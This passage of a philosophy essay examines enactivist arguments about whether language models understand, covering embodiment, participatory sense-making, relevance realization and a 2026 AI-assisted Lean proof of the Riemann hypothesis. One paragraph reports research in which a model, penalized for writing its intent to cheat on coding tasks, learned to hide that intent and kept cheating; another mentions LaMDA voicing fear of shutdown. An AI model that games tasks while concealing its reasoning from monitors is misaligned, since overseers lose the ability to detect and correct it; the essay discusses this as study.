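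They use this reasoning against a story by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts replying in place of one castaway. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus doesn't know what its messages mean, since it has never seen a coconut or anything else on the islands. They expected a question about how to build a coconut catapult to expose it, but Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. Cappelen and Dever add that a few scholars' reactions to an odd story can't outweigh billions of real conversations with ChatGPT.

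Those conversations are good evidence of competence but weaker evidence about meaning. The octopus's messages would also convince the castaways, so anyone who finds that story persuasive will expect ChatGPT to convince its users whether or not it means anything.

Cappelen and Dever's reply to the objection from embodiment is stronger. They point out that many people can't walk, eat with teeth or speak aloud, so thinking can't require a typical human life. They answer the complaint that ChatGPT never encounters the world by arguing that being told something is a way of encountering facts. If someone tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, it will give a 99.9 percent probability that a marble drawn at random is red. If they add that the drawn marble is small, it will conclude that the marble isn't red. ChatGPT's link to the marbles through text is indirect,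 but so is a person's link to them through light and the eyes.

A critic might answer that people can check what they hear by looking, while a model can only collect more text. Cappelen and Dever respond that further testimony can also correct testimony, and that nobody can step outside all evidence to compare it with the world. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, similarly argue that knowledge can rest on earlier knowledge without any direct contact with its objects. Most people know about the Roman Empire this way. It is less clear that all of a person's knowledge could be like this, since somebody had to see the things that witnesses reported, although that somebody doesn't have to be the person who learns from the report.

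These replies give good reason to think that a model's words can refer to things, but reference requires very little understanding. A driver whose mechanic says that the alternator has failed can ask what a new alternator costs without knowing what an alternator does. She doesn't know how it works or what happens when it fails, but she could learn most of that from a book.

### Why cameras may not be enough

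Adding cameras and microphones would solve the problem if it were only a lack of sensory input. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply here too: the sensors would only give the system more symbols, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) sums it up. Enactivists also think that more input is not enough, but for a different reason.

A robot that turns its own camera can learn how its movements change the view, which it couldn't learn from any collection of photographs. Sensorimotor enactivists could accept this as a step toward perception. Enactivists who trace meaning back to life would object that seeing food more clearly doesn't give the robot a need to eat.

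Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reach a similar point from neuroscience. They argue that signals from inside the body, such as hunger and temperature, are more than another kind of input like sound or images. A person can look at a landscape without having to act, but she must keep her temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits or she will die. They also report that a model mistook a slightly rotated pattern of dots for a constellation, though people easily recognize a human figure in it. They suspect that people do better partly because they know how bodies move from moving their own.

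Kadambi and colleagues therefore propose giving models internal states to monitor and keep steady. An enactivist such as Thompson would probably say that this has the same problem as the robot vacuum cleaner, since a number that engineers program a model to keep above zero is not something the model itself needs.

Better ratings from future models wouldn't refute this position, because a model could match people's ratings for every sense and every movement and still have no needs. But the enactivist also can't use today's poor ratings for movement as evidence that models don't understand, since on her view they wouldn't understand even if the ratings were perfect.

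## Language as something people do together

A child learns the word "sorry" by saying it to people who are cross with her and seeing how they respond, because she can't learn it by looking at or touching something. Enactivists who study language start from cases like this and treat speaking as a way for people to act on one another. So they mainly ask whether an AI system can take part in a conversation, and are less concerned with how its words connect to things.

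### How an interaction takes over

Two people walking toward each other in a narrow corridor both step to the same side, then both step to the other. Each wants to get past, but every matching sidestep leaves them face to face, which makes another one likely. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, use this example to show that an interaction can keep itself going against the wishes of everyone in it. The interaction ends only when one person does something different, such as waving the other through.

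People synchronize like this easily. De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite a 1997 experiment in which pairs of people swung pendulums by hand and tried not to synchronize. They succeeded when they couldn't see each other but tended to synchronize when they could.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction by two conditions. The participants must regulate their contact so that it takes on an organization of its own, and each must remain an autonomous agent throughout. People at a crowded bus stop warm one another, but nobody regulates the exchange of heat, so this isn't a social interaction. A dance in which one partner gives up all control isn't one either, because that partner is no longer acting autonomously.

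An interaction can also change what people mean. On a video call with a slight delay, one speaker praised a presentation, heard nothing for a moment and seems to have expected disagreement. She added that it was good if one liked that kind of work. Her colleague, who may have shared her enthusiasm at first, replied that somebody had to do it. The delay led them to a less favorable opinion than either may have started with. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this participatory sense-making, in which people coordinate how they make sense of things and can reach meanings that none of them would have reached alone.

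Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher (2014), in *From participatory sense-making to language*, describe an experiment that supports the idea. Two people in separate rooms each moved a sensor along the same virtual line and felt a tap on the finger whenever it met the other person's sensor, a fixed object, or a shadow that copied the other person's movements. All the taps felt the same, and people couldn't reliably tell the sensor from the shadow, but they still clicked most often on each other's sensors. When the two sensors met, both people felt a tap and tended to turn back, so they kept meeting, whereas someone who met a shadow turned back alone.

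This is good evidence that an interaction can produce some of the results that people usually credit to individual minds. But the explanation doesn't require the participants to be alive, since two simple programs that turned back at every contact would also keep meeting.

In a 1985 study that De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite, babies interacted with their mothers over a video link and became upset when researchers replaced the live picture with a recording from earlier in the same session. The mother in the recording looked just as friendly, but she no longer reacted to the baby. A chatbot does react to what its user has just said, but it fails the condition that both parties must be autonomous.

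### Utterances that need an answer

In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher extend this account to language. They start from a "primordial tension" between what a person is trying to do and what keeps the encounter going, as in the corridor example. *Enaction for QBists* (2024) compares this to the tension in a cell, which has to be both open and closed to its environment. Someone in a conversation likewise has to let others affect her without giving up her autonomy.

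One way to manage the tension is through acts that people complete together. A mother can put a toy in front of her baby by herself, but she can't give it to the baby by herself, because giving requires someone to take. Holding the toy out is only a partial act. In their 2014 paper, Cuffari and colleagues develop an account of language from such acts, in steps that include these:

1. People build up a stock of partial acts that fit together, such as offering and taking.
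2. They use some acts to correct others. If a visitor reaches for a Japanese woman's business card with one hand, she can keep hold of it and look at his other hand until he uses both.
3. Some acts come to dictate their own response, as a raised palm tells someone to stop. This helps strangers deal with each other, but a person who uses only such acts dominates others, who may then resist or leave.
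4. People avoid this by taking turns. Each turn is an utterance, and the listener has to work out what the speaker means by it.
5. Having been on both sides, people can also direct themselves, as when someone carrying a full tray mutters "slowly".

The order is conceptual, and Cuffari and her co-authors don't claim that language evolved this way. Some tropical birds take turns singing, presumably without having gone through the earlier steps.

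*Enaction for QBists* summarizes the enactive view as "Language doesn't represent things. Language does things." That is too simple, because a driver who reads a "Bridge closed" sign turns around as a result of learning something about the bridge.

Cuffari and colleagues think that abstraction and reasoning grow out of the last step. This gives enactivists a way to explain how creatures with bodily needs come to write proofs, because a mathematician checking a proof can both assert a claim and object to it, as two people would in conversation. But a language model that checks its own reasoning does much the same. Cuffari and colleagues add that people can direct themselves only because others once directed them against their immediate intentions. Engineers have corrected the model too, perhaps more often than any parent corrects a child, but it is hard to say whether it had any intentions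 to overrule.

### Whether data can capture a language

Birhane and McGann (2024) apply the enactive view to language models in *Large Models of What?* They argue that exaggerated claims about the models depend on two assumptions. One is that a language such as English is a distinct and complete thing that a model could capture. The other is that data can contain all of it. If language is something people do, they reply, it is never complete, and no collection of text can be a full record of it. They also identify three features of enacted language that the models lack:

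- Embodiment: people speak with voices, faces and hands, in particular places, and all of this affects what their words do.
- Participation: speakers constantly adjust to one another. In conversation, people ask for clarification about once every 84 seconds.
- Precariousness: a conversation or a friendship can break down if people don't keep it going, so speakers have something to lose.

Birhane and McGann's main example is algospeak, the coded wording people use to get past moderation on social media. Platforms such as TikTok use software to find posts on restricted subjects, and may remove them or show them to fewer people. Users therefore write "unalive" when discussing suicide and "seggs" when discussing sex. If the software starts detecting one of these words, users can invent another. Birhane and McGann use algospeak to show people changing a language together because something is at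 stake for them, such as an account, an income or contact with others in the same trouble.

Algospeak shows that a record of a language goes out of date. But someone returning from a year at sea would also find new words she didn't know, and like her, a model can often work out what they mean from the sentences around them. The stronger argument is that people coin these words to protect their accounts, whereas a model that invents a code word at a user's request has no account to protect.

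AI training has produced something a little like algospeak. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported penalizing a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave out such remarks and often went on cheating. This is a weaker case, because there was no community to take up a new expression, but it shows that pressure from a monitor can change how a model uses words without anyone telling it to hide anything.

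The education researcher Stephen Downes objects that he doesn't know anyone who would call language models complete in either of Birhane and McGann's senses. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz comes fairly close to doing so. *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) describes his view that language works by generating suitable continuations of itself, not by pointing to reality. If he is right, a system that generates such continuations leaves out nothing essential to language. Downes's objection still weakens the completeness part of Birhane and McGann's argument. Nobody knows the whole of English, so an incomplete grasp of a language can't be the same as none. Their case therefore depends mainly on the three missing features.

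### The patterns people leave in text

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that language models write so well, despite all they lack, because people leave patterns in text as they make sense of their lives, and the models capture the statistical outline of these patterns. They compare language to a glove that hands have shaped through use and that now guides any hand that slips into it. In this comparison, a language model is like an empty glove moved by electronics, which looks as if it had a hand inside.

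They gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about the pandemic, asking whether people had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. GPT-3 answered that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They give a similar explanation for why LaMDA, a Google model, told an engineer that it had a deep fear of being shut down. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, says much the same, and the idea has since become a cliché. Readers can easily miss the cliché and imagine an author who means it, because until recently almost every text this complex had an author.

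Durt and colleagues think that these patterns explain the models' abilities better than understanding does. This is convincing for the survey answer and LaMDA's fear, but less so for a new proof. Most ways of recombining familiar steps give an invalid proof, so the model has to select the few that work, and the presence of patterns in mathematicians' writing doesn't explain how it does so. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Froese later returned to what such competence implies.

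In a later paper, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes context, which includes the whole situation in which people use words, from co-text, the surrounding text. He thinks a model has only co-text and, like Searle, that cameras would just give it more of the same. The same argument could apply to the signals from a person's eyes, so he needs a reason why those signals give her a world. His reason is that people and things mean something to a baby before it knows any words, which brings the argument back to sense-making. He adds that co-text can make up for much of the missing context, because people's words are closely interwoven with their situations.

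Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". They call it an automaton because it carries out complex operations without setting its own norms, and an interlocutor because it can hold a conversation and acts as an intermediary between people and what others have written. They also say that it has a textual body, the writing it learned from, which people with living bodies produced and which still carries the structure of their purposes and experiences. This links the model to living bodies but doesn't give it one, because a bad conversation doesn't affect the training text the way an injury affects a hand, which hurts and may heal.

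They use partial acts to explain why talking to ChatGPT can feel like talking to someone. People sometimes play both sides of an exchange, as when they rehearse an argument with an absent friend. ChatGPT's replies come from outside the user, but the user still imagines an agent behind them. This explains the feeling of company better than it explains the help people get, since a mistake the model finds in someone's tax return is real even if the partner is imagined.

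### Letters, dead authors and a long misunderstanding

A woman moving out of a house leaves the next tenant, whom she has never met, a letter explaining how to restart the boiler. The tenant reads it and does so. Neither has adjusted to the other as people do in conversation. De Jaegher and Di Paolo limited their 2007 account to face-to-face encounters, so the letter isn't a counterexample, but an enactive account of language has to cover letters too. Figueiredo and Cuffari (2022) say that symbols allow people to interact with a sign across great distances in time. An enactivist can add that both of them first learned to use language with other people. That is plausible, but it changes the requirement from taking part in an interaction now to having taken part in one earlier.

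Someone reading the letters of the Roman philosopher Seneca can't ask him what he meant or have him correct her, but she may still understand him well. As Durt points out, readers consider why an author wrote a text and in what situation, and they can do this without the author's help. The lack of a reply is therefore no reason to deny that a model can understand a text. Critics describe chatbots as responding to everything without meaning any of it, which is the reverse of Seneca's case, since he can't respond but meant what he wrote.

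The hardest case is a chatbot that keeps notes between conversations. Suppose a teacher asks it for "short" texts for her class, meaning texts with few ideas, but it gives her a few dense sentences. After a week she complains, and it asks whether she wants fewer words or fewer points, then records her answer. Two weeks later it asks whether a quiz should be "short your way", and she starts using a similar phrase. Cuffari and colleagues use the term "private pragmatics" for ways of interacting that particular partners work out between them.

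Ole Pütz and Elena Esposito argue that chatbots handle conversational trouble by using feedback from their human partners, without understanding what is going on. This fits the first week, when nothing improved until the teacher complained. But people also need feedback to clear up misunderstandings, and in this case the chatbot identified the two things she might have meant. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026), which analyzes videos of people using ChatGPT, describes how the timing people set defines ChatGPT's role in the interaction. The teacher likewise decides when each conversation starts, which gives her more control over the relationship than the chatbot has.

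The exchange has much of what participatory sense-making requires, because each side adjusted to the other and they arrived at an expression neither had used before. But by De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, it is a social interaction only if the chatbot is autonomous. That depends on the earlier argument about self-maintenance, and weeks of successful repair don't make the chatbot autonomous. Strasser and Schwitzgebel, in *Quasi-Sociality*, consider a category between mere tool use and proper social interaction. That seems to describe this case better, though it leaves open whether the chatbot understood the teacher.

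### Taking part with nothing at risk

Some philosophers think a speaker can take part in language without having something to lose. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) argues that language models can participate even though they have no minds or intentions. He distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. When a model says that Paris is the capital of France, people can infer that Paris is in France, and the model can revise its answers when someone corrects it. But it doesn't treat what it says as a commitment for which others can hold it accountable.

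Leighton also imagines someone absent-mindedly scribbling "It's raining" on a piece of paper without meaning to tell anyone anything. A passerby can still read the note and act on it, so he concludes that words can play a part in people's lives without communicative intentions. This is right, but nobody thinks the note understands rain. A model does much more than the note, because it can explain and correct itself, but something can still take part in Leighton's sense without understanding anything.

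*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* sets a stricter standard by distinguishing linguistic agency from the ability to produce language and from the use of language for a task. A linguistic agent's words have consequences that become part of its own continuing life. Such consequences seem important for promises. If a man says he will be at the station at six and doesn't come, his friend may stop trusting him, and that risk is part of what makes his words a promise. Such consequences matter much less for a report that the bridge is closed, which a stranger can give and then forget.

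Making a promise is also different from understanding one. A judge with nothing at stake in a contract may understand it better than the people who signed it. An enactivist can reply that the judge has made agreements of her own. Like the reply about the paralyzed woman who follows a play, this appeals to the person's past rather than to anything she has at stake now. Birhane and McGann allow that artificial linguistic agents may one day be possible. If the reply about the judge is right, such an agent would need a history in which its conversations with people had affected how things went for it.

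## Relevance, and what AI success does to the argument

Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers without bodies or concerns of their own would fail at tasks such as open conversation. For decades they did fail, and he could point to those failures as evidence that they lacked something. It is hard to show that a system lacks something if the lack makes no difference to what the system can do. AI systems now hold conversations and prove theorems, so enactivists who rely on his argument have to decide which part of it to give up.

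### Picking out what matters

People betting on a racehorse usually look at its age, jockey and past races. Dreyfus pointed out that other facts can decide a race, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just fought with the owner. A bettor who knows about the allergy and sees goldenrod in flower beside the track will realize that the allergy matters, and she won't consider the color of the grandstand. Nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter to a race, because in some circumstances almost any fact could.

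The relevance problem is how a system picks out, from endlessly many facts, the few that matter to what it is doing now. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out because it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too. A second robot tries to work out everything that would follow from pulling the wagon, and the bomb goes off while it is still checking the effect on the color of the walls. A third sorts the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it has to consider each irrelevant one in order to dismiss it, and the bomb goes off while it is working through thousands of them. A rule about which facts to consider would help only if the robot also had a way to determine when to use it.

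Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because their bodies, needs and skills organize a situation before they think about it. Only a few things stand out to them, so they never start from a neutral list of facts. For example, people see a chair as something to sit on because they get tired and their knees bend. Dreyfus concluded that a computer, which has no body and wants nothing, would have to rely on explicit rules, and that no set of rules would be enough.

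This explains how people might avoid the problem, but not why there should be no other way to avoid it. By 1992 Dreyfus was also discussing neural networks, which learn from examples rather than explicit rules. He doubted that a network would generalize from its examples as people do unless it had human needs and something like a human body. Language models have neither, yet they mostly generalize in ways people find sensible. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the people who wrote the training text had bodies and needs, and that their sense of what matters shaped what they wrote. That is plausible, but it means a system can get much of the benefit of having a body and needs by training on text from people who have them.

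Barandiaran and Almendros describe the effect of Dreyfus's argument as a cease-fire. Machines could beat people at any task with fixed rules, but they could not manage a trip to the grocery store, creative writing or comforting humor. Language models ended the cease-fire by explaining jokes, translating with attention to context and learning new tasks from one or two examples.

### Caring about being right

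The philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers lacked something besides common sense. "The trouble with artificial intelligence," he wrote in a 1979 paper on understanding language, "is that computers don't give a damn." He considered a sentence in which someone leaves a raincoat in the bathtub because "it" was still wet. Readers know that "it" is the raincoat, because only the raincoat's being wet would be a reason to put it there. He argued that following a story can also require a sense of what it is to have a life that goes well or badly.

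In later work Haugeland tied this to truth. A chess player who sees her opponent move a rook diagonally objects, and if she didn't care, she wouldn't really be playing chess. A scientist who gets an impossible reading likewise looks for a fault in the equipment, and if she keeps finding none, she may have to give up the theory that made the reading impossible. He thought that claims can be about the world only if someone insists in this way on getting them right.

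In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, from judgment, which requires caring about the difference between one's representation of the world and the world itself. A navigation system may direct a driver onto a bridge that a flood has carried away. The route is correct according to the system's map, but the driver brakes because she cares whether the bridge is really there. Smith left open whether a machine could one day have judgment.

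AI systems can now handle the raincoat sentence easily. Barandiaran and Almendros note that researchers have declared obsolete the Winograd schema challenge, a test made up of similar sentences. So a system can pass Haugeland's examples of common sense whether or not it cares about anything. His later requirement, that getting things right must matter to the system, is harder to dismiss. It differs from the usual enactive requirement, which is that staying alive must matter to the system. Haugeland's version therefore suits mathematics better than a requirement based on metabolism, but it gives no reason why only a living thing could meet it.

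### Whether relevance can be computed

A recent version of the argument applies to every possible algorithm. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) distinguish small worlds from large ones. Chess is a small world because its rules specify every piece, square and legal move in advance. A restaurant owner works in a large world, where clear signals are rare and almost anything might turn out to matter. The researchers, who include the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, use "relevance realization" for the way an organism turns an ill-defined situation into a problem it can deal with.

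Jaeger and colleagues argue that formal problem solving requires a goal, a set of possible actions and a space of solutions to search. In a large world, someone first has to decide which features of the situation belong in that space. If that decision is itself a search, it needs its own space, and so on without end. Rules of thumb shorten a search, but each works only in certain situations. To choose the right one, the system has to recognize what kind of situation it is in, which requires already knowing which features are relevant. They conclude that relevance realization can't be entirely algorithmic. Since they think that even bacteria realize relevance, they also conclude that life can't be entirely algorithmic.

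On their own account, relevance depends on an organism's goals, which come from its need to keep producing itself, and on its body. For example, water is like syrup to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that has to drill its way through, while viscosity hardly affects a porpoise, which needs a streamlined shape.

The regress is a problem, but organisms have to stop it somewhere too. A bacterium has an evolved sensor that responds to sugar, so it doesn't have to examine everything in the water and decide that sugar is relevant. Whatever stops the regress has to work without a prior judgment about what is relevant, and training may build something like that into a neural network. In a language model, numbers fixed in training determine how much weight each piece of text gets, and the model doesn't need a further rule for when to apply them.

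Jaeger and colleagues would answer that an algorithm always works within a frame that a programmer provided, if only indirectly, as when a network learns from unlabeled data. A language model's frame is its list of tokens. But tokens can form any sentence about goldenrod, jockeys or anything else people have described, so this frame excludes far less than the rules of chess do.

They also compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They ask why the world should be completely formalizable if mathematics isn't. But a limit on formal systems doesn't show that living things are free of it, and bettors overlook things too. Jaeger and colleagues claim only that algorithms can't capture relevance realization completely, so an algorithm might still do as well as any person. A blog review of *Naturalizing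 relevance realization* objects that their argument assumes classical computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information. That objection may help the computational theory of mind, but not today's language models, which run on ordinary computers.

Jaeger and colleagues' case is strongest for relevance to oneself. If nothing is good or bad for a system, then no fact can be relevant to its own welfare. But an accountant looks for receipts that matter to her clients' taxes, not her own, and finds them. Jaeger and colleagues could say that she looks only because she has goals of her own, such as earning a living. This explains why she does the work, but not how she recognizes the right receipts.

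### Froese's dilemma

Frank and colleagues also connect relevance to life, and their book describes organisms as creating "worlds of relevance". According to Tom Froese's preprint *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, they maintain that no AI system comes close to realizing relevance. Froese, himself an enactivist, thinks this claim took much of its force from earlier failures in AI. He argues that language models have now overcome the problem of commonsense knowledge in practice, which confronts enactivists with a dilemma. Four statements bring it out:

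1. Open-ended competence with language requires sense-making.
2. Sense-making requires a living body.
3. Large language models have open-ended competence with language.
4. Large language models have no living body.

These claims can't all be true, and hardly anyone disputes the fourth. Froese takes the third as given, so he thinks enactivists must give up one of the first two and accept either that competence doesn't need sense-making or that sense-making doesn't need a living body. Someone could still deny the third, but would then have to explain away AI's growing record of success.

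Giving up the first statement lets enactivists say that language models are competent but make sense of nothing. Froese warns that this would weaken Frank and colleagues' central claim, that human cognition is intertwined with lived experience. If a system without experience can identify the facts relevant to a problem, people's ability to do so is no longer good evidence that thinking rests on experience. Enactivists could reply that birds need feathers to fly although aircraft don't. They could then still claim that human thinking rests on experience, but only as a claim about how people happen to think.

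Froese gives up the second statement. He proposes recognizing language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a "technologically-mediated embodiment". Enactivists could then ask which features of sense-making are universal and which belong only to organic life. This is a considerable change from *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, which he wrote with Durt and Fuchs. He also needs a new account of stakes, since the usual one depends on staying alive.

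Froese's argument for this choice has a gap. Much of the evidence that conversation requires sense-making was that machines without it couldn't converse. If such machines can now converse, we lose that evidence and much of the reason to infer sense-making from conversation. The regress argument might replace it, but Jaeger and colleagues use that argument to deny that any algorithm could realize relevance, so Froese can't simply borrow it. He can still argue that separating competence from sense-making would cause problems for Frank and colleagues. That gives them a reason to dislike the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false.

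### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematics is a good test of these options because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. A friendly reader, by contrast, may find more sense in a chatbot's reply than the chatbot put there.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, bears on how regularly prime numbers occur. Near a large number t, roughly one number in every log t is prime. Adding up these proportions gives li(x), an estimate of π(x), the number of primes up to x. When x is one million, li(x) is about 78,628 and π(x) is 78,498.

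The hypothesis itself concerns the zeta function, which takes the value zero at infinitely many points. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, Riemann thought, they all lie on a single line. If he was right, the estimate can never be far off. For every x from 2,657 upward,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · log x / 8π

At a million, the right-hand side is about 550, and the actual error is only about 130.

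The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a check of all 175,187 files. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems without finding an error. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the day after its release.

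*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest shows that a certain sum over primes stays below a limit throughout long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum over that limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. The third rules out zeros to the left, because zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side.

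### What Alpöge contributed

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an idea of how the two worked together. They took their lead from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. In its simplest form, the method limits how many points, N, can have some property. One constructs a polynomial of degree d that is zero at all of these points, and zero m times over at each. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so:

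mN ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

The more repeats there are, the tighter the limit. But whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified case, and he guided the work to a setting that resembled it. They then considered imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum of length X, or a thousand in a row if X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

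Alpöge chose the problem and did much of the framing that Jaeger and colleagues say no algorithm can do. Quanta Magazine's dispatch on mathematics and AI, *Transformation*, says that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent AI results. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that OpenAI had released hundreds of results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Human guidance therefore can't explain AI mathematics in general, though it may explain a good deal about this proof.

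Another explanation is that Claude was drawing on mathematics that people had already worked out and written down, and it certainly was. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that on very early analysis the argument appeared to use the full power of two large modern fields, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry.

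But human number theorists had the same results and hadn't found the proof. Tim Gowers made a similar point about an earlier OpenAI result. According to Quanta, that result used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but Gowers thought the solution itself shouldn't be credited to any human. Sedimentation explains where the materials came from, but not how Claude and Alpöge chose among them. The proof also fits Husserl's picture poorly, because he assumed that every result people now take on trust had once been evident to somebody, and parts of this proof may never have been evident to anyone.

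The proof is weaker evidence about relevance than it looks. Lean specifies every legal step, so mathematics written in it is a "small world" in Jaeger and colleagues' sense, even though it is enormous. Chess programs also choose well among astronomically many moves, and nobody thinks they have solved the relevance problem. An ordinary conversation in which a model brings up the goldenrod unprompted bears more directly on that problem.

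The length of the proof might suggest a poor sense of relevance. Rubinstein's page also covers a shortened version, released on November 25, that has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. It is hard to know how much of the excess came from Claude. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had let the written version grow long for fun. It ran to about 60,000 pages, and his initial claim of 250,000 was a joke.

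### What understanding adds to a proof

Mathematicians have had to separate proving something from understanding it. Brian Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was outrageous of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post by the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage (2026), disagrees. It argues that a proof once could exist only if its author understood it, but that proof and understanding are now separate, and that with the proof available, "the work on RH can begin". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a blunter description of the gap from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, who said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

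An example from arithmetic shows what "why" means here. Consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof notes that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², so if the sum is a square at one stage, it is a square at the next. A computer can easily check this proof. Someone who lays out pebbles in a square can see that adding an L-shaped border always makes the next square, and that the borders contain 3, 5, 7 and so on. Both proofs are correct, but many people feel that only the pebbles show them why the result holds.

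The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede call these two notions of proof logical and intelligible in *After Math* (2026), written in September about OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A logical proof is one that a machine could check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to one another, connect with what they know and use on other problems. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, also by De Toffoli and Duede, adds that an intelligible proof lets a mathematician check a result without trusting anyone else.

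On their view, an answer without an intelligible proof isn't a solution, and they define intelligibility by what human mathematicians can grasp. That may be right about what mathematicians want, but it doesn't settle whether Claude understood anything. The experts can't yet follow the proof, which shows only that the experts don't understand it. If a human recluse wrote an equally baffling proof, people might still say that the recluse understood it.

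The evidence about the systems is mixed. Suggesting √X lifts looks like having an idea, since it identifies the step a whole strategy depends on. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems, so AI can also help with the explaining. But the main inequality in the draft depends on thirteen hypotheses that the draft doesn't prove outright. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't correspond to the written version published with it. If a mathematician's explanation of her proof described a different proof, her colleagues would doubt that she understood her own.

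Mathematics therefore makes it easier to believe that a system can be competent without sense-making. This is a fairly small problem for Frank and colleagues' claim that scientific abstractions need lived experience to be meaningful, since a correct proof that nobody understands is compatible with it. It is a bigger problem for their claim about relevance, which was supposed to explain how creatures cope at all. If a system can navigate fifty years of number theory without realizing relevance, they need to explain what realizing relevance adds.

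### Where AI systems still fail

The remaining option, denying that the systems are really competent, is no longer credible in mathematics. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Someone could still deny competence elsewhere. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Jaeger and colleagues should expect this, since a wedding takes place in a large world.

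Some failures do look like failures of relevance. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within about forty days at 0.05 percent, and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. When it reviewed the forecast later, it said its biggest mistake was ignoring the fact that someone was asking. People rarely ask for the odds on a 167-year-old problem over the next forty days, so the question was a hint that something had happened. This is the kind of fact Dreyfus had in mind. But Claude did recognize its relevance afterward, and human forecasters had also thought a proof was years away.

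Barandiaran and Almendros describe a more general pattern as of 2025, in which high average scores could hide "pockets of unpredictable failure". Large studies suggested that larger models and further training might not fully remove these weaknesses and could make errors harder to predict. There were still tasks that people could do without special expertise and models couldn't, but they were getting harder to find. Models improved so fast that the makers of ARC-AGI, a test meant to measure general intelligence, released a harder version in March 2025 and an even harder one that July.

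Some failures are perceptual, as when a model mistook a human figure made of dots for a constellation. Sensorimotor enactivists would expect such errors from a system that has never moved around, but poor image processing or too little training on the right pictures would also explain them. These errors don't fit the relevance argument particularly well, because a model that misreads a picture has usually gone wrong before it has to determine which facts matter.

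Unpredictable failure is more troubling, since a person who knows the answer to an easy question normally knows it each time. But Dreyfus predicted wholesale failure outside fixed rules, not scattered failures that are getting harder to find. Anyone who still denies the competence must base that claim on the remaining failures, and another year of engineering could refute it.

### What could be at stake for a prover

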